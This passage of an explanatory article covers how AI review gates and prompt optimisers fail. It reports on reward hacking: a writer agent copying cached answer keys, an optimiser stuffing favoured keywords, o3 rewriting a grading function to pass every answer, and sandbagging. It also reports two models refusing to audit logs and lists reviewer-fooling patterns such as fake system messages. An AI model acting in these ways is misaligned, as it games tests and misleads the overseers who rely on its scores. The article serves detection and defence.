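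The software ran two kinds of loop. In one, the writer reads a contract or a single clause and reports what is wrong with it, the reviewer compares the report with a reference answer, and another model, the optimiser, rewrites the writer's instructions. A compliance answer gets separate marks for deciding whether the clause breaks the rules, quoting the offending passage and explaining the fault. In the other loop, the reviewer rates directories of code from 1 to 5, and the optimiser rewrites the reviewer's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. Wahi measures closeness by the share of ratings that match exactly and by the average error in points.

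These cases show in some detail how failures can happen, but not how likely they are. They come from one organisation's experience with one family of models. The ten test suites have between 9 and 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run, though repeating a run usually changed the result by at most one case. The code and data are not public, so outsiders can't check the figures. Wahi came across the failures while working on other things and warns against drawing conclusions from how often each kind appears. The paper also announces eleven failures but lists twelve.

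### The rubric that disappeared

In an early prototype of the code-rating loop, the optimiser replaced the rubric in the reviewer's instructions with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]". With nothing to grade against, the reviewer wrote prose that contained no ratings. The program that read its replies couldn't find the fields it expected, and its error handling filled in a 3 for each of them, so every directory got a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the selection rule picked the instructions that had lost their rubric.

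A reviewer that gives every article the same score can have a lower average error than one that can tell better articles from worse ones. Suppose experts give four articles 2, 3, 3 and 4. A reviewer that ranks the articles perfectly but scores each one a point too high has an average error of 1. A program that prints 3 every time has an average error of 0.5. Wahi's original reviewer gave scattered 4s and 5s, while the reference ratings were closer to the middle.

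The surrounding code caused this failure, and a measure that rewards middling guesses contributed to it. Singh and colleagues had seen trained reviewers drift towards the middle of the scale for a similar reason, but here no model had to learn to give middling scores because a programmer had written one into the error handling. Wahi reports that only a human audit caught the promotion, although a table in the same paper counts the incident among those that automatic checks rejected.

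Default scores can distort results even when nothing is being optimised against them. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for models that read images as well as text, kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only how the scoring software treats an answer it can't parse. Accuracy moved by up to 22 percentage points. The effect was largest on a task with two possible answers, where the software could fall back on the more common one and often be right. In two cases where 27 to 29% of answers couldn't be parsed, the choice of fallback moved accuracy by 21 points on the two-answer task, but by only 4 to 7 points on a task where a random fallback had more options to choose from.

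*Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) found a related fault in a biomedical workflow, whose scoring software returned a perfect 1.0 for precision or recall when there was nothing to count. The workflow also stored every error that a person added as high severity, because the form had no field for severity. The paper's proposed remedy is simple and probably right. The software should print "not applicable" when there is nothing to count, and keep separate labels for "no error", "not reviewed" and "parse failure".

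Such code can also throw away good work. In another of Wahi's cases, the optimiser changed the required output from a single object in JSON, a common format for structured data, to a list of findings. The writer's findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the list. Depending on how the software handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or the new instructions scored 0% and the loop discarded them.

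Checking that a reply parses doesn't catch every failure. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found LLM reviewers that returned valid but empty JSON, which a parser accepts. The failures also depended on language and prompt. One model whose replies almost always parsed still failed often when it had to reason step by step in Greek.

### Keywords in place of better reading

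For the compliance suites, an LLM decides whether the writer's explanation of a fault matches the one a human contract reviewer wrote. The LLM gave a lot of weight to certain stock terms, and the optimiser rewrote the writer's instructions so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the writer got no better at finding faulty clauses.

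The reviewer rewarded the use of certain keywords. Nobody had told the optimiser about them, but it gamed the reviewer by turning their use into a standing instruction.

The starting figure may have been wrong too. Wahi describes a clause about revenue targets that both the writer and the human reviewer flagged as out of place in a services agreement. The human explained that the clause didn't suit that type of contract, while the writer said that a contractor doesn't control revenue. The LLM failed the writer's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If the LLM often did that, some of the failed explanations behind the 23.1% deserved to pass, and the preamble helped them pass along with the bad ones. The pass rate doesn't show how many there were of each.

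The samples are also small, with no compliance suite having more than 19 cases. If each rate comes from a single run of one suite, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13 and 80.0% must be something like 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15, so the two rates cover different numbers of cases. The jump is still large, but it is probably based on about a dozen explanations.

### Answers left in the working folder

In early benchmark runs, the writer had tools for reading files, and its working folder still held the results of previous evaluations. The writer listed the folder's contents, opened the result files, found the expected answer for the current case and copied it. In one log, it reasoned, "We will output this exact string." It passed all 47 cases in the contract-analysis suite, compared with 32 (68.1%) without the files and tools.

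The same thing happened in six suites. Every compromised run scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

The reviewer correctly approved answers that matched the reference. The fault was in the surrounding code, which left the answer key where the writer could read it. This failure did not require an optimiser, but one would have made it worse, because the loop cannot distinguish good versions of the instructions from bad ones if every version scores 100%.

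A mistake in the test suite created a canary case that exposed the writer. The case's expected answer was that the full stop in a standard preamble was a fatal breach of compliance. No honest reading of the contract produces that answer, so an honest writer could pass at most 46 of the 47 cases, or 97.9%.

The 31.9-point gap may overstate the cheating, because the clean runs removed the file tools as well as the cached answers. Some of the writer's instructions told it to open a reference file first, and four cases timed out without the tools until the optimiser rewrote those instructions. A writer that could consult its reference material, but not the answer key, might have scored somewhat higher.

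### How one wrong label removed the tax rules

A program converted the human reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string in each record's metadata. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even where the reviewer had stated plainly that it broke the rules. The program labelled one agreement as compliant even though it lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required.

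The writer correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the reviewer compared this with the label and scored it as a false alarm. To fix the supposed error, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the writer's instructions. The score went up, and the writer stopped checking for a defect that it had been catching.

The labels failed, or more exactly the program that produced them. The reviewer and the optimiser both did what their designers intended.

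Wahi concludes that optimisation generally exploits a reviewer's errors instead of averaging them out. This is truer of some errors than others. With the independent random noise that Gao and colleagues considered, a higher score still means somewhat better work on average. But a wrong label gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, so more attempts do not average out the error.

The suite's small size probably mattered too. If three other cases with correct labels had tested the same tax rules, deleting the rules would have gained one case and lost three, and the loop would have rejected the change. A suite of fewer than 20 cases may well have only one that tests a given rule. Teams with small suites should therefore closely review any edit that deletes a rule, starting with the label that prompted it.

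### Errors that wait for an optimiser

Wahi classes only three of the failures as reward hacking: the copied answers, the keyword preamble, and a reviewer tuned too closely to a small sample. Deleting the tax rules is a borderline case. It raised the pass rate without improving the work, but nothing in the optimiser's input showed that the label was wrong. The rest are ordinary faults, and some would do little harm in a system that scored each piece of work only once.

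Leniency is the most familiar failure. One backend service kept allocating memory inside a busy loop without releasing it, which would eventually crash the program. The reviewing model gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. A utility library had live passwords written into its code and silently discarded every error. The model also gave this a 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. It had evidently read the relevant lines but misjudged them, so telling it to read more carefully might not help.

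These two inaccurate scores matter little to a team that only wants a rough idea of its code quality. But if a model is optimised against the same reviewer, tidying names becomes an easier way to raise its score than releasing memory.

The reviewer could also put trivial errors ahead of serious ones. One contract had a stray semicolon and a 36-month initial term with automatic renewal, which broke the company's limits on contract length. The writer flagged the term, but the reviewer failed the answer for not flagging the semicolon.

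The list also includes fixed rules. Ordinary code checked whether the writer had quoted the right passage by dividing the number of words shared by the quotation and the reference passage by the number of words in the two combined, counting shared words once. Scores below 0.5 failed. If the reference passage has 60 words and the writer quotes only the 25 that matter, the score is 25/60, or 0.42, and a correct answer fails. Adding ten words of preamble from the same passage would raise the score to 0.58. Persuasive writing can't sway such a rule, but an optimiser could still learn to pad quotations until they pass. Wahi doesn't report that this happened.

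### Six attempts to improve the reviewer

Wahi tried to correct a lenient reviewer by giving it a better rubric. The results below are from the code-rating suite of 54 directories. The paper's percentages convert to whole directories, which make the size of the changes easier to see.

| Round | Change to the reviewer's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
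| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Cap on scores for memory leaks in backend code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Cap on scores for unclosed subscriptions in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric gained nothing. The sixth round kept the rubric's wording and changed only the order of the output, so that the reviewer had to write its reasons before giving a score. An LLM produces text from left to right, so a score that comes first can't draw on reasons written after it, and those reasons may only defend that score. The step-by-step checks in round 4 may have achieved so little because the score still came first.

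Wahi calls the reordering the most effective change of the whole effort and measures its gain from round 5. That comparison is fair in that only the order differed, but round 5 was also the worst round. Measured from the original rubric, the gain is 5.6 percentage points, or three directories, and repeating a run can shift the result by one directory. Even the gain of five directories since round 5 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. If all five were new matches and no directory stopped matching, an exact paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06, and any lost matches would raise it. The drop in average error, from 0.72 to 0.57, also suggests an improvement.

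It is also unclear how closely the reviewer came to agree with senior engineers, who had scored only 15 of the 54 directories. The team tuned a strong model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then used it to label the other 39. For those 39, a "match" means that the reviewer agreed with another model. Wahi admits that this treats an LLM's ratings as ground truth, which the rest of the paper argues against, but explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

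This also makes another finding harder to interpret. With the final instructions, the reviewer matched the human scores on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning but only 51.9% of the full suite of 54, and Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. If the 15 are part of the 54, as the description implies, the reviewer matched 12 of them and only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting would produce that pattern, but so would mistakes in the 39 labels that a model wrote.

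Other research is mixed on whether reasons should come before the rating. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that analysis before the rating did better on 85% of its evaluation metrics. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation altogether, which generally hurt performance on easier material. On harder material, weaker models often got much worse, but a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

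Work from 2026 is less favourable to the rule that the justification should come before the score. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), putting the justification first in a fact-checking task raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), asking for the score first improved agreement with human annotators and cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate arrangement in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, the critique also fitted the verdict better in that order. A team with a few dozen human-scored examples can easily test both orders before choosing one.

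A reviewer that writes its reasons before its verdict can even use them to justify leniency. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a reviewer of AI-built web applications that, in early runs, found real problems, explained them away as unimportant, and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

In this case, rewriting the instructions did help. The engineer read the reviewer's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt to address them. After several rounds the grading became reasonable, though the reviewer still missed bugs in less-used features. Wahi's four rounds of rewriting did not help, but the two reviewers worked under different conditions. Anthropic's could click through the running application as a user would, and each criterion had its own minimum score, so a handsome design couldn't make up for a broken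 feature. Success was also judged by one engineer's opinion rather than by a count of matching scores.

The writer in that system also had the grading criteria in its instructions. The engineer noticed that one phrase in the criteria, "the best designs are museum quality", pushed the designs towards a similar look.

### Approval by default

Developers of a retry loop must decide when it stops and what happens to work that never passed. *Source code for honegumi_rag_assistant.nodes.reviewer* is a file from Honegumi RAG Assistant, a tool that writes Python scripts for planning experiments. An LLM reviews each script and can send it back twice. After that, according to the file's description, the software approves the code "regardless of quality" so that the loop can't run forever.

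If the reviewer rejects the first two versions of a script, the software releases the third without review. The software also approves a script by default if the review fails with an error, so during an outage at the model's provider it would approve every script, though each approval would carry a note of the error. The code shows that the tool is designed to behave this way, but there is no record of a bad script being released as a result.

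A rule to publish whatever draft is left after the last permitted attempt can undo the work of a strict reviewer. If the magazine's software followed this rule and revision didn't help, every bad draft would be published, however good the reviewer was. Sending the remaining drafts to an editor instead would also end the loop.

A reviewer can also give credit for unfinished work. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used a second LLM to audit suspicious passing scores and found 143 that the evidence didn't support. The agents had timed out, got stuck in loops, or written text that looked like a tool call without calling a tool. The original reviewer had accepted plausible descriptions of the work as evidence that it was done.

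A reviewer may also have nothing to read. *AI Reviews That Read Nothing* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a personal set-up in which a model reads the release notes for each software update and answers "safe to apply", "needs attention" or "do not apply unattended". To find the notes, a script guessed the address of the project's code repository from the package's name. When Mikhalev checked 100 packages in September, 34 of the guessed repositories didn't exist.

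Most of those 34 reviews were still to come, but four had already happened. On 10 September, a single release of a product called Dify triggered four reviews with no release notes behind them, and all four came back as "needs attention". The statement that the notes couldn't be retrieved appeared only in the last section, and people read the top line. The surrounding code failed, but luckily the failure led to warnings rather than approvals. An uninformative warning does less damage than an uninformative approval, at least until people get used to ignoring the warnings. Mikhalev's remedy is a fixed rule that accepts an address only if the repository exists and contains the exact version in use.

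When several reviewers score the same draft, averaging their scores can hide an empty review. *Defensive Multi‑Agent Scoring* (Romitelli, 2026) describes a pipeline for reviewing blog posts in which one reviewer had in effect returned nothing, yet the software calculated the final score as though that reviewer had given an opinion. The progress display looked normal throughout.

The weights in the same pipeline added up to 1.1, and it was unclear whether the software corrected for this. If it didn't, a post that every reviewer scored at 75 would receive 82.5 and pass a threshold of 80.

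Romitelli first tried discarding the whole run whenever a reviewer failed, but that proved too brittle. He settled on a design that leaves the failed review out of the average, keeps it visible in the record, and reports a failure if no valid reviews remain. This is one developer's account, and the post doesn't include the scoring code. The design also has a gap if the reviewers have different jobs. Suppose the magazine used one reviewer for style and another for sources. If the source reviewer crashed, the average would reflect only style, and an article with hollow citations could pass because it was well written. Such a gate also needs a rule about which reviews must be present.

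## How can a team tell that a gate is being gamed?

The clearest sign of gaming is that the reviewer's scores keep rising while scores against ground truth stay flat or fall. A team has to measure both on the same work to see this, as Zhou did by hiding an answer key from a model that reviewed its own mathematics.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained writers to produce summaries with GPT-4 as the reviewer. People also judged the summaries at ten checkpoints, which are copies of the writer saved at intervals during training. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human judgements fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. By the fourth, the drop was already larger than normal fluctuation could explain. Across the experiments, a drop beyond normal fluctuation typically appeared three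 checkpoints before the writer's win rate with human judges fell below 50%.

Correlation can also fall without any gaming. If every draft improves, the scores bunch together at the top of the scale, and small disagreements between the reviewer and the humans lower the correlation more. A team should therefore look at the average scores too. If the humans' average is rising along with the reviewer's, the writer is probably still learning something useful.

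### A hidden check on a sample

The magazine could run such a check without asking its editors to read every article. Each month, its software would pick 30 published articles at random, and an editor would check their sources without knowing the reviewer's scores. The results would go into a record that the writer, the reviewer and the optimiser have no access to. If the engineers used these results to choose the writer's instructions, the check would become another target for optimisation.

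The articles have to be a random sample, because an editor who picks the suspicious ones can't estimate how common the problem is. If one published article in ten has hollow citations, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the rate is one in fifty, the chance is only 45%. A sample this small also can't reliably detect gradual change, since a rise from 5% to 10% only raises the expected number of bad articles from 1.5 to 3.

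A sample of published articles shows what share of them are bad. To work out the reviewer's false-positive rate, which is the share of all bad drafts that it passes, the editor must also check some rejected drafts.

A team that also knows when the gaming started can return to the last clean version of the writer and recheck everything published since. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used an auditing agent, a model that could search the saved outputs from a training run, to find when gaming began. In the three cases where it succeeded, the agent first skimmed outputs from the whole run and picked out a suspicious pattern. It then found one checkpoint before the pattern spread and one after, and narrowed the gap between them. In a fourth case, it compared only the first and last checkpoints, which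 can reveal gaming but not when it started. Most of the successful cases involved visible patterns such as repeated words or templates, so the method may work less well on subtler gaming.

### Why one round of human checking is not enough

Good agreement with human judges in one comparison doesn't show that a reviewer will stay reliable. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* (Dietz, 2026) explains why, using search systems as the example. Researchers show that an LLM reviewer agrees with people about the systems that exist at the time. Developers then build the same kind of LLM judgement into their systems, for example to rank results or filter training data. The reviewer now grades systems that share its preferences, and nobody has tested whether it agrees with people about those.

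Dietz illustrates the circularity with BM25, an old method that ranks documents by keywords. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score, but this would not make it a perfect search method.

Building an LLM's judgements into a system can improve it, and Dietz reports that the gains hold up when people assess the results. But these gains don't make the old comparison valid for the new systems, so Dietz recommends collecting fresh human judgements on current outputs in every evaluation cycle. Using several reviewers or varying their prompts doesn't remove this need, because developers can build those into their systems too.

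Dietz argues that human judgement is different because nobody can embed it as a reusable component, but a team can train a model to imitate the human judgements it has collected, and a writer can then game the imitation. The human judgements are a safe check only as long as the team keeps them out of training and makes new ones. It makes sense for the magazine to repeat the check on current articles whenever the writer, the reviewer, the rubric or either model's instructions change.

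### Predicting the first exploit before training

Sampling detects gaming after it has begun. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tries to predict which weakness in a reviewer a writer will exploit first. It calculates each pattern's exposure, which is its frequency times its acceptance rate, and multiplies this by the number of responses in a training step to get the average number of rewards the pattern earns per step.

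Suppose each step has 256 responses, and the reviewer has two weaknesses.

| Worthless pattern | Share of responses that contain it | Share of those that the reviewer accepts | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 61% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 |

The writer will probably exploit pattern A first, because at the start it earns more than twice as many rewards as pattern B. An engineer who tested only the reviewer would worry more about pattern B.

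The frequencies are invented, but the acceptance rates come from one of the reviewers in the study, a small mathematics model. It accepted "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct" in place of an answer 61% of the time. Its acceptance rate was 90% for a claim that unspecified theorems proved the answer correct.

To measure exposure, the researchers took 14 worthless patterns from earlier studies, including a lone bracket, random characters and fake system messages. They submitted an example of each as the answer to 471 mathematics problems and counted how often each reviewer accepted it. They then sampled 4,000 responses from the writer, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to see how often it produced each pattern.

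Only 19 of the writer's 174,760 responses to the candidate problems fitted one of the 14 patterns, so the researchers planted the patterns in examples used to fine-tune the writer before reinforcement learning. They made three versions of the writer, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven reviewers, each of which compared the writer's answer with a reference answer. A fixed rule checked the answers separately, but its results didn't affect training. A pattern counted as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that type rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

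This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the writer first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the writer's most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs it was neither, so either factor alone would have identified the wrong pattern.

A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well it resisted gaming. One reviewer scored 97.9% on the writer's normal responses, while the model it was built from scored 93.3%. But the more accurate reviewer accepted a lone bracket as an answer 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the other. On hard problems, writers exploited the more accurate reviewer in all three runs and the other in only one run.

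A team can also use exposure to estimate roughly when an exploit will take hold. In the main runs, the number of steps before the first exploit took hold was roughly 280 divided by the number of rewards per step. By this rule, pattern A would take about 90 steps. In six later runs with fewer planted patterns, exploits took hold about a third sooner than the rule predicted, so it's safer to treat the estimate as the latest point at which an exploit is likely to take hold.

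### Hard prompts and banned patterns

Every exploit in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the writer had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before training. None occurred on easy problems, even when exposure was high. An accepted response has a stronger effect on training when few others in its group pass. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit's effect was about 2.6 times as strong on hard problems as on easy ones.

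A pattern also has to pass more often than the writer's average response. Early in training, the vulnerable reviewers accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems but almost two-thirds on easy ones. So a pattern that passes 61% of the time is well above average on hard problems and slightly below average on easy ones, where the writer does as well or better by solving the problem. The hard and easy sets also drew on two problem collections in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

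This suggests measuring exposure separately on the hardest tasks. The magazine might find few hollow citations across all its commissions but many in articles whose source documents lack the necessary figures.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected a single pattern, and recorded their predictions in advance. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two runs, they banned the pattern that the reviewer accepted most often, and the writer exploited the same pattern as before because it had never relied on the banned one. In the other two, they banned the pattern that the writer had exploited first. The writer switched to another pattern, and the ban delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

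The failed prediction shows why a pattern's acceptance rate needs to be compared with the average. The prediction, based on exposure, was that the writer would exploit fake system messages, which the reviewer accepted 30% of the time. But the reviewer accepted 26% of all responses, so fake messages had almost no advantage, and the writer exploited a different pattern.

The six runs with fewer planted patterns had only two each, which made up 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one pattern while either frequency or acceptance alone predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs, but in three of them the other pattern later overtook the predicted one. Once most responses use pattern A, its 61% pass rate is average, and pattern B's 90% becomes an advantage if the writer still produces it. Exposure at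 the start of training can't reliably predict this later reversal, so a team should measure exposure again during training.

The evidence is limited to one small writer model, which solved problems with whole-number answers, and to patterns short enough for code to recognise. The 12 exploited runs started from only three versions of that writer. The three runs without planted patterns produced no exploits in 300 steps, so the study doesn't show how gaming begins naturally. A team also can't calculate the exposure of a pattern that isn't on the list.

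Newer reviewers may also have fewer of these simple weaknesses. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" 1.5% of the time and almost none of the other patterns, but Qwen3.6-35B still accepted a lone bracket 85% of the time. A team can easily run the same test on its own reviewer, although a team reviewing articles would need examples of hollow citations and invented quotations instead of brackets.

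### Changing the form and keeping the content

A team can also look for gaming without a list of patterns or a known answer. Akter and colleagues' Evaluator Stress Test checks whether a score depends more on an output's form than on its content. Software makes five versions of the output with a different layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, while keeping the meaning and approximate length. It makes five more versions that keep the layout but paraphrase the text or extract its main points. The reviewer scores all ten, and the software calculates

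form share = drop from changing form / (drop from changing form + drop from changing content)

Suppose one of the magazine's articles scores 17. With a different layout, its average score falls to 13, a drop of 4. With different content, the average falls to 16, a drop of 1. The form share is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.6, so the test flags the article.

The share is supposed to stay between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range when one change raises the score. In one of the researchers' own examples of gaming, changing the form lowered the score by 0.31 and changing the content raised it by 0.12, which gives a share of about 1.6. The content changes are also a weak comparison because they are paraphrases, and a good paraphrase preserves content.

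The researchers report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 human-labelled examples for the best of eight combinations of task and reviewer. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that were gamed, and recall is the share of gamed outputs that the system flagged. The average over all eight combinations is about 72% precision and 76% recall. These figures are for a system that combines the stress test with correlation tracking and a check for invalid reasoning, and most of its performance remained when the researchers removed the stress test.

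The practical meaning of these numbers depends on how common gaming is. About 17% of the labelled outputs were gamed, and the reported false-alarm rate was 6.2% of honest outputs. The table applies that false-alarm rate and the reported recall to 1,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs that are gamed | Gamed outputs flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 134 | 51 | 72% |
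| 5% | 39 | 59 | 40% |
| 1% | 8 | 61 | 11% |

In the first case, a person who reads the flagged outputs would find gaming in most of them, but in the last case they would find it in only one in nine.

The test also misses gaming that doesn't depend on layout. Akter and colleagues built three sets of such cases, with 150 examples each. The stress test alone caught 14% of confident falsehoods, 12% of answers that flattered the user and 18% of fabricated citations. The magazine's hollow citations would usually escape it, because they work just as well in paragraphs as in bullet points. Correlation tracking caught between 67% and 71% of these cases, but it needs human judgements to compare against. Once human checks show that a writer is probably gaming the reviewer, the stress test is useful mainly for finding out how.

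### Canary cases

After a faulty reference answer happened to expose the copying in the contract suite, Wahi began planting one impossible case that looks like the others in each suite. If a writer gets a perfect score, the software starts an audit before anyone uses the new instructions.

A canary case can reveal that the writer got the hidden answer, even when nobody knows how. A rule that searches for suspicious file access catches only the methods its programmer anticipated. Wahi's automatic checks made 13 rejections and reversals in about fifty rounds of optimisation, one of them because of a canary case.

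Checking the canary case itself is safer than waiting for a perfect total, because a writer that copies the answer to this impossible case could still fail an ordinary one through a formatting error. A reviewer can also pass a canary case by mistake. If its false-positive rate is 10%, an honest writer will pass a single canary in about one run in ten, so a team should look at the log before concluding that the writer cheated.

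A writer could defeat the method by recognising the canary and deliberately failing it. Wahi hasn't seen this happen but doesn't rule it out. Teams should also keep canary cases out of the failures they show the optimiser. Otherwise, the optimiser may add a false rule to the writer's instructions to fix the impossible case, much as a wrong label led it to delete the tax rules.

### How much a held-out set can show

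Canary cases reveal leaked answers, and a held-out set can reveal a writer or optimiser that has adapted too closely to the cases it was tuned on. Wahi permanently splits each larger suite into training and held-out cases, with the same proportion of passes and failures in each. The optimiser has access only to the training cases. After each round, the software records the pass rate on the held-out cases but doesn't reveal which ones failed.

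The largest suite had 81 training cases and 19 held-out cases. Optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim that the improvement generalised.

The 11.1-point gain was nine cases out of 81, and the 10.5-point held-out gain was two out of 19. Repeating a run can easily change the result by one case, which would have made the held-out gain 5.3 or 15.8 points. The match between the two gains therefore looks more precise than it is, though it is still better evidence than an unchanged held-out score would have been.

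Wahi's other held-out sets had four to eight cases each, so a single case moved the pass rate by 12.5 to 25 percentage points. Wahi treats these sets only as a rough warning of a problem and uses no held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

A small held-out set can also cause false alarms. Wahi's software warns of overfitting when the training pass rate rises and the held-out pass rate doesn't. Suppose a new instruction fixes one case in ten and breaks none. With five held-out cases, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it fixes none of them, and the software would warn about a real improvement. With 19 cases, the chance is 14%.

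The magazine would also need to check the held-out articles against their sources, because the same reviewer grades them and will miss the same kinds of errors. A team that repeatedly picks the version with the best held-out score is optimising for the held-out set, even if the optimiser never sees its cases.

### Reading the optimised instructions

When an optimiser rewrites a model's instructions, the team can read what changed. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tests whether gaming is easier to see in those instructions than in the written reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning. It uses GEPA, software in which one LLM reads a writer's responses and scores, then proposes better instructions.

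The experiments used three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. One rewarded the writer for choosing a wrong answer whenever the question hinted at it. Another rewarded it for agreeing with false beliefs, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. The third is closest to a review gate. The writer had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and list reasons why each link might be invalid. An LLM reviewer read both the chain and the list, so the writer could improve its score by leaving flaws off the list.

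The researchers checked whether the instructions or the reasoning clearly described the gaming in responses where it had occurred. Among models that gamed the reward often, the optimised instructions usually explained the exploit in detail, while the trained models' reasoning tended to mention it only in passing, if at all.

A team can also edit instructions, which it can't do with a model's weights. When another LLM deleted the lines that described the exploit, gaming and the faulty reward both fell, and the quality of the work rose. The LLM had a known exploit to look for, so its task was easier than finding an unknown one.

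Two choices probably made the exploits easier to read. The researchers picked tasks simple enough for a model to game without writing any reasoning, which puts the reasoning at a disadvantage. In most runs, they also told the optimiser to look for ways to game the reward, although they found signs that the advantage remained without that instruction.

Some gaming also looks harmless when read. An attentive reader might notice the preamble full of favoured terms that Wahi's optimiser added. But the magazine's "attach a source to every figure" sounds like good editorial advice, and an editor would discover the problem only by opening the citations it produced.

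Prompt optimisation may still be an efficient way to look for weaknesses before reinforcement learning, which needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the writer in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments. A team could run the optimiser first, read the instructions that score best and fix the exploits they describe.

### False alarms when models audit logs

Writers that work as agents leave long logs, often too many for people to read. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent about $400,000 on AI calls in 2026 to investigate one incident with about 1,300 agent transcripts. Its investigators warned that one of the auditing models often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading.

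METR (2025) released MALT, a set of agent logs that people had labelled for misbehaviour. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditing models caught 80 to 90% of the bad logs. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the logs.

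Every auditor recognised reward hacking in one log, where OpenAI's o3 had to solve a programming problem. The model found that it shared a code library with the grading software and changed the grading function so that every answer would pass.

Because most logs are honest, an auditor with a 5% false alarm rate can flag more honest logs than gamed ones. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 logs contain gaming, and the auditor catches 95 of them. It will also flag 495 honest logs. Someone must then read 590 logs, about five in six of them honest, to find the 95 real cases. Reducing the false alarms means missing more real cases.

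Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The company in the example could make that estimate without reading any of the flagged logs:

share of gamed logs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of gamed logs caught − false-alarm rate)

With 5.9% flagged, this gives (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or the correct 1%. But if the true rate of false alarms were 4%, the same 5.9% would imply that 2.1% of the logs were gamed. When gaming is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can double the estimate. The rate measured on MALT may also not apply to another company's logs, because METR notes that the dataset's natural examples of misbehaviour are few and lack variety.

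Honest failures are especially hard for an auditor to tell from gaming, because both can give poor work a high score. Kezendirane (2026) tested this in *Hacking or Just Failing?* with a small agent that had to match orders with delivery records. The visible score was the share of listed orders that the agent had marked complete. The agent could raise the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work, but it could also score highly by honestly recording the wrong quantities.

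To tell these cases apart, Kezendirane undid the suspicious action and recalculated the score. If restoring the removed orders lowered the score, removing them had inflated it. The magazine could likewise delete hollow citations and ask the reviewer to score the article again, to see whether the citations had raised its score.

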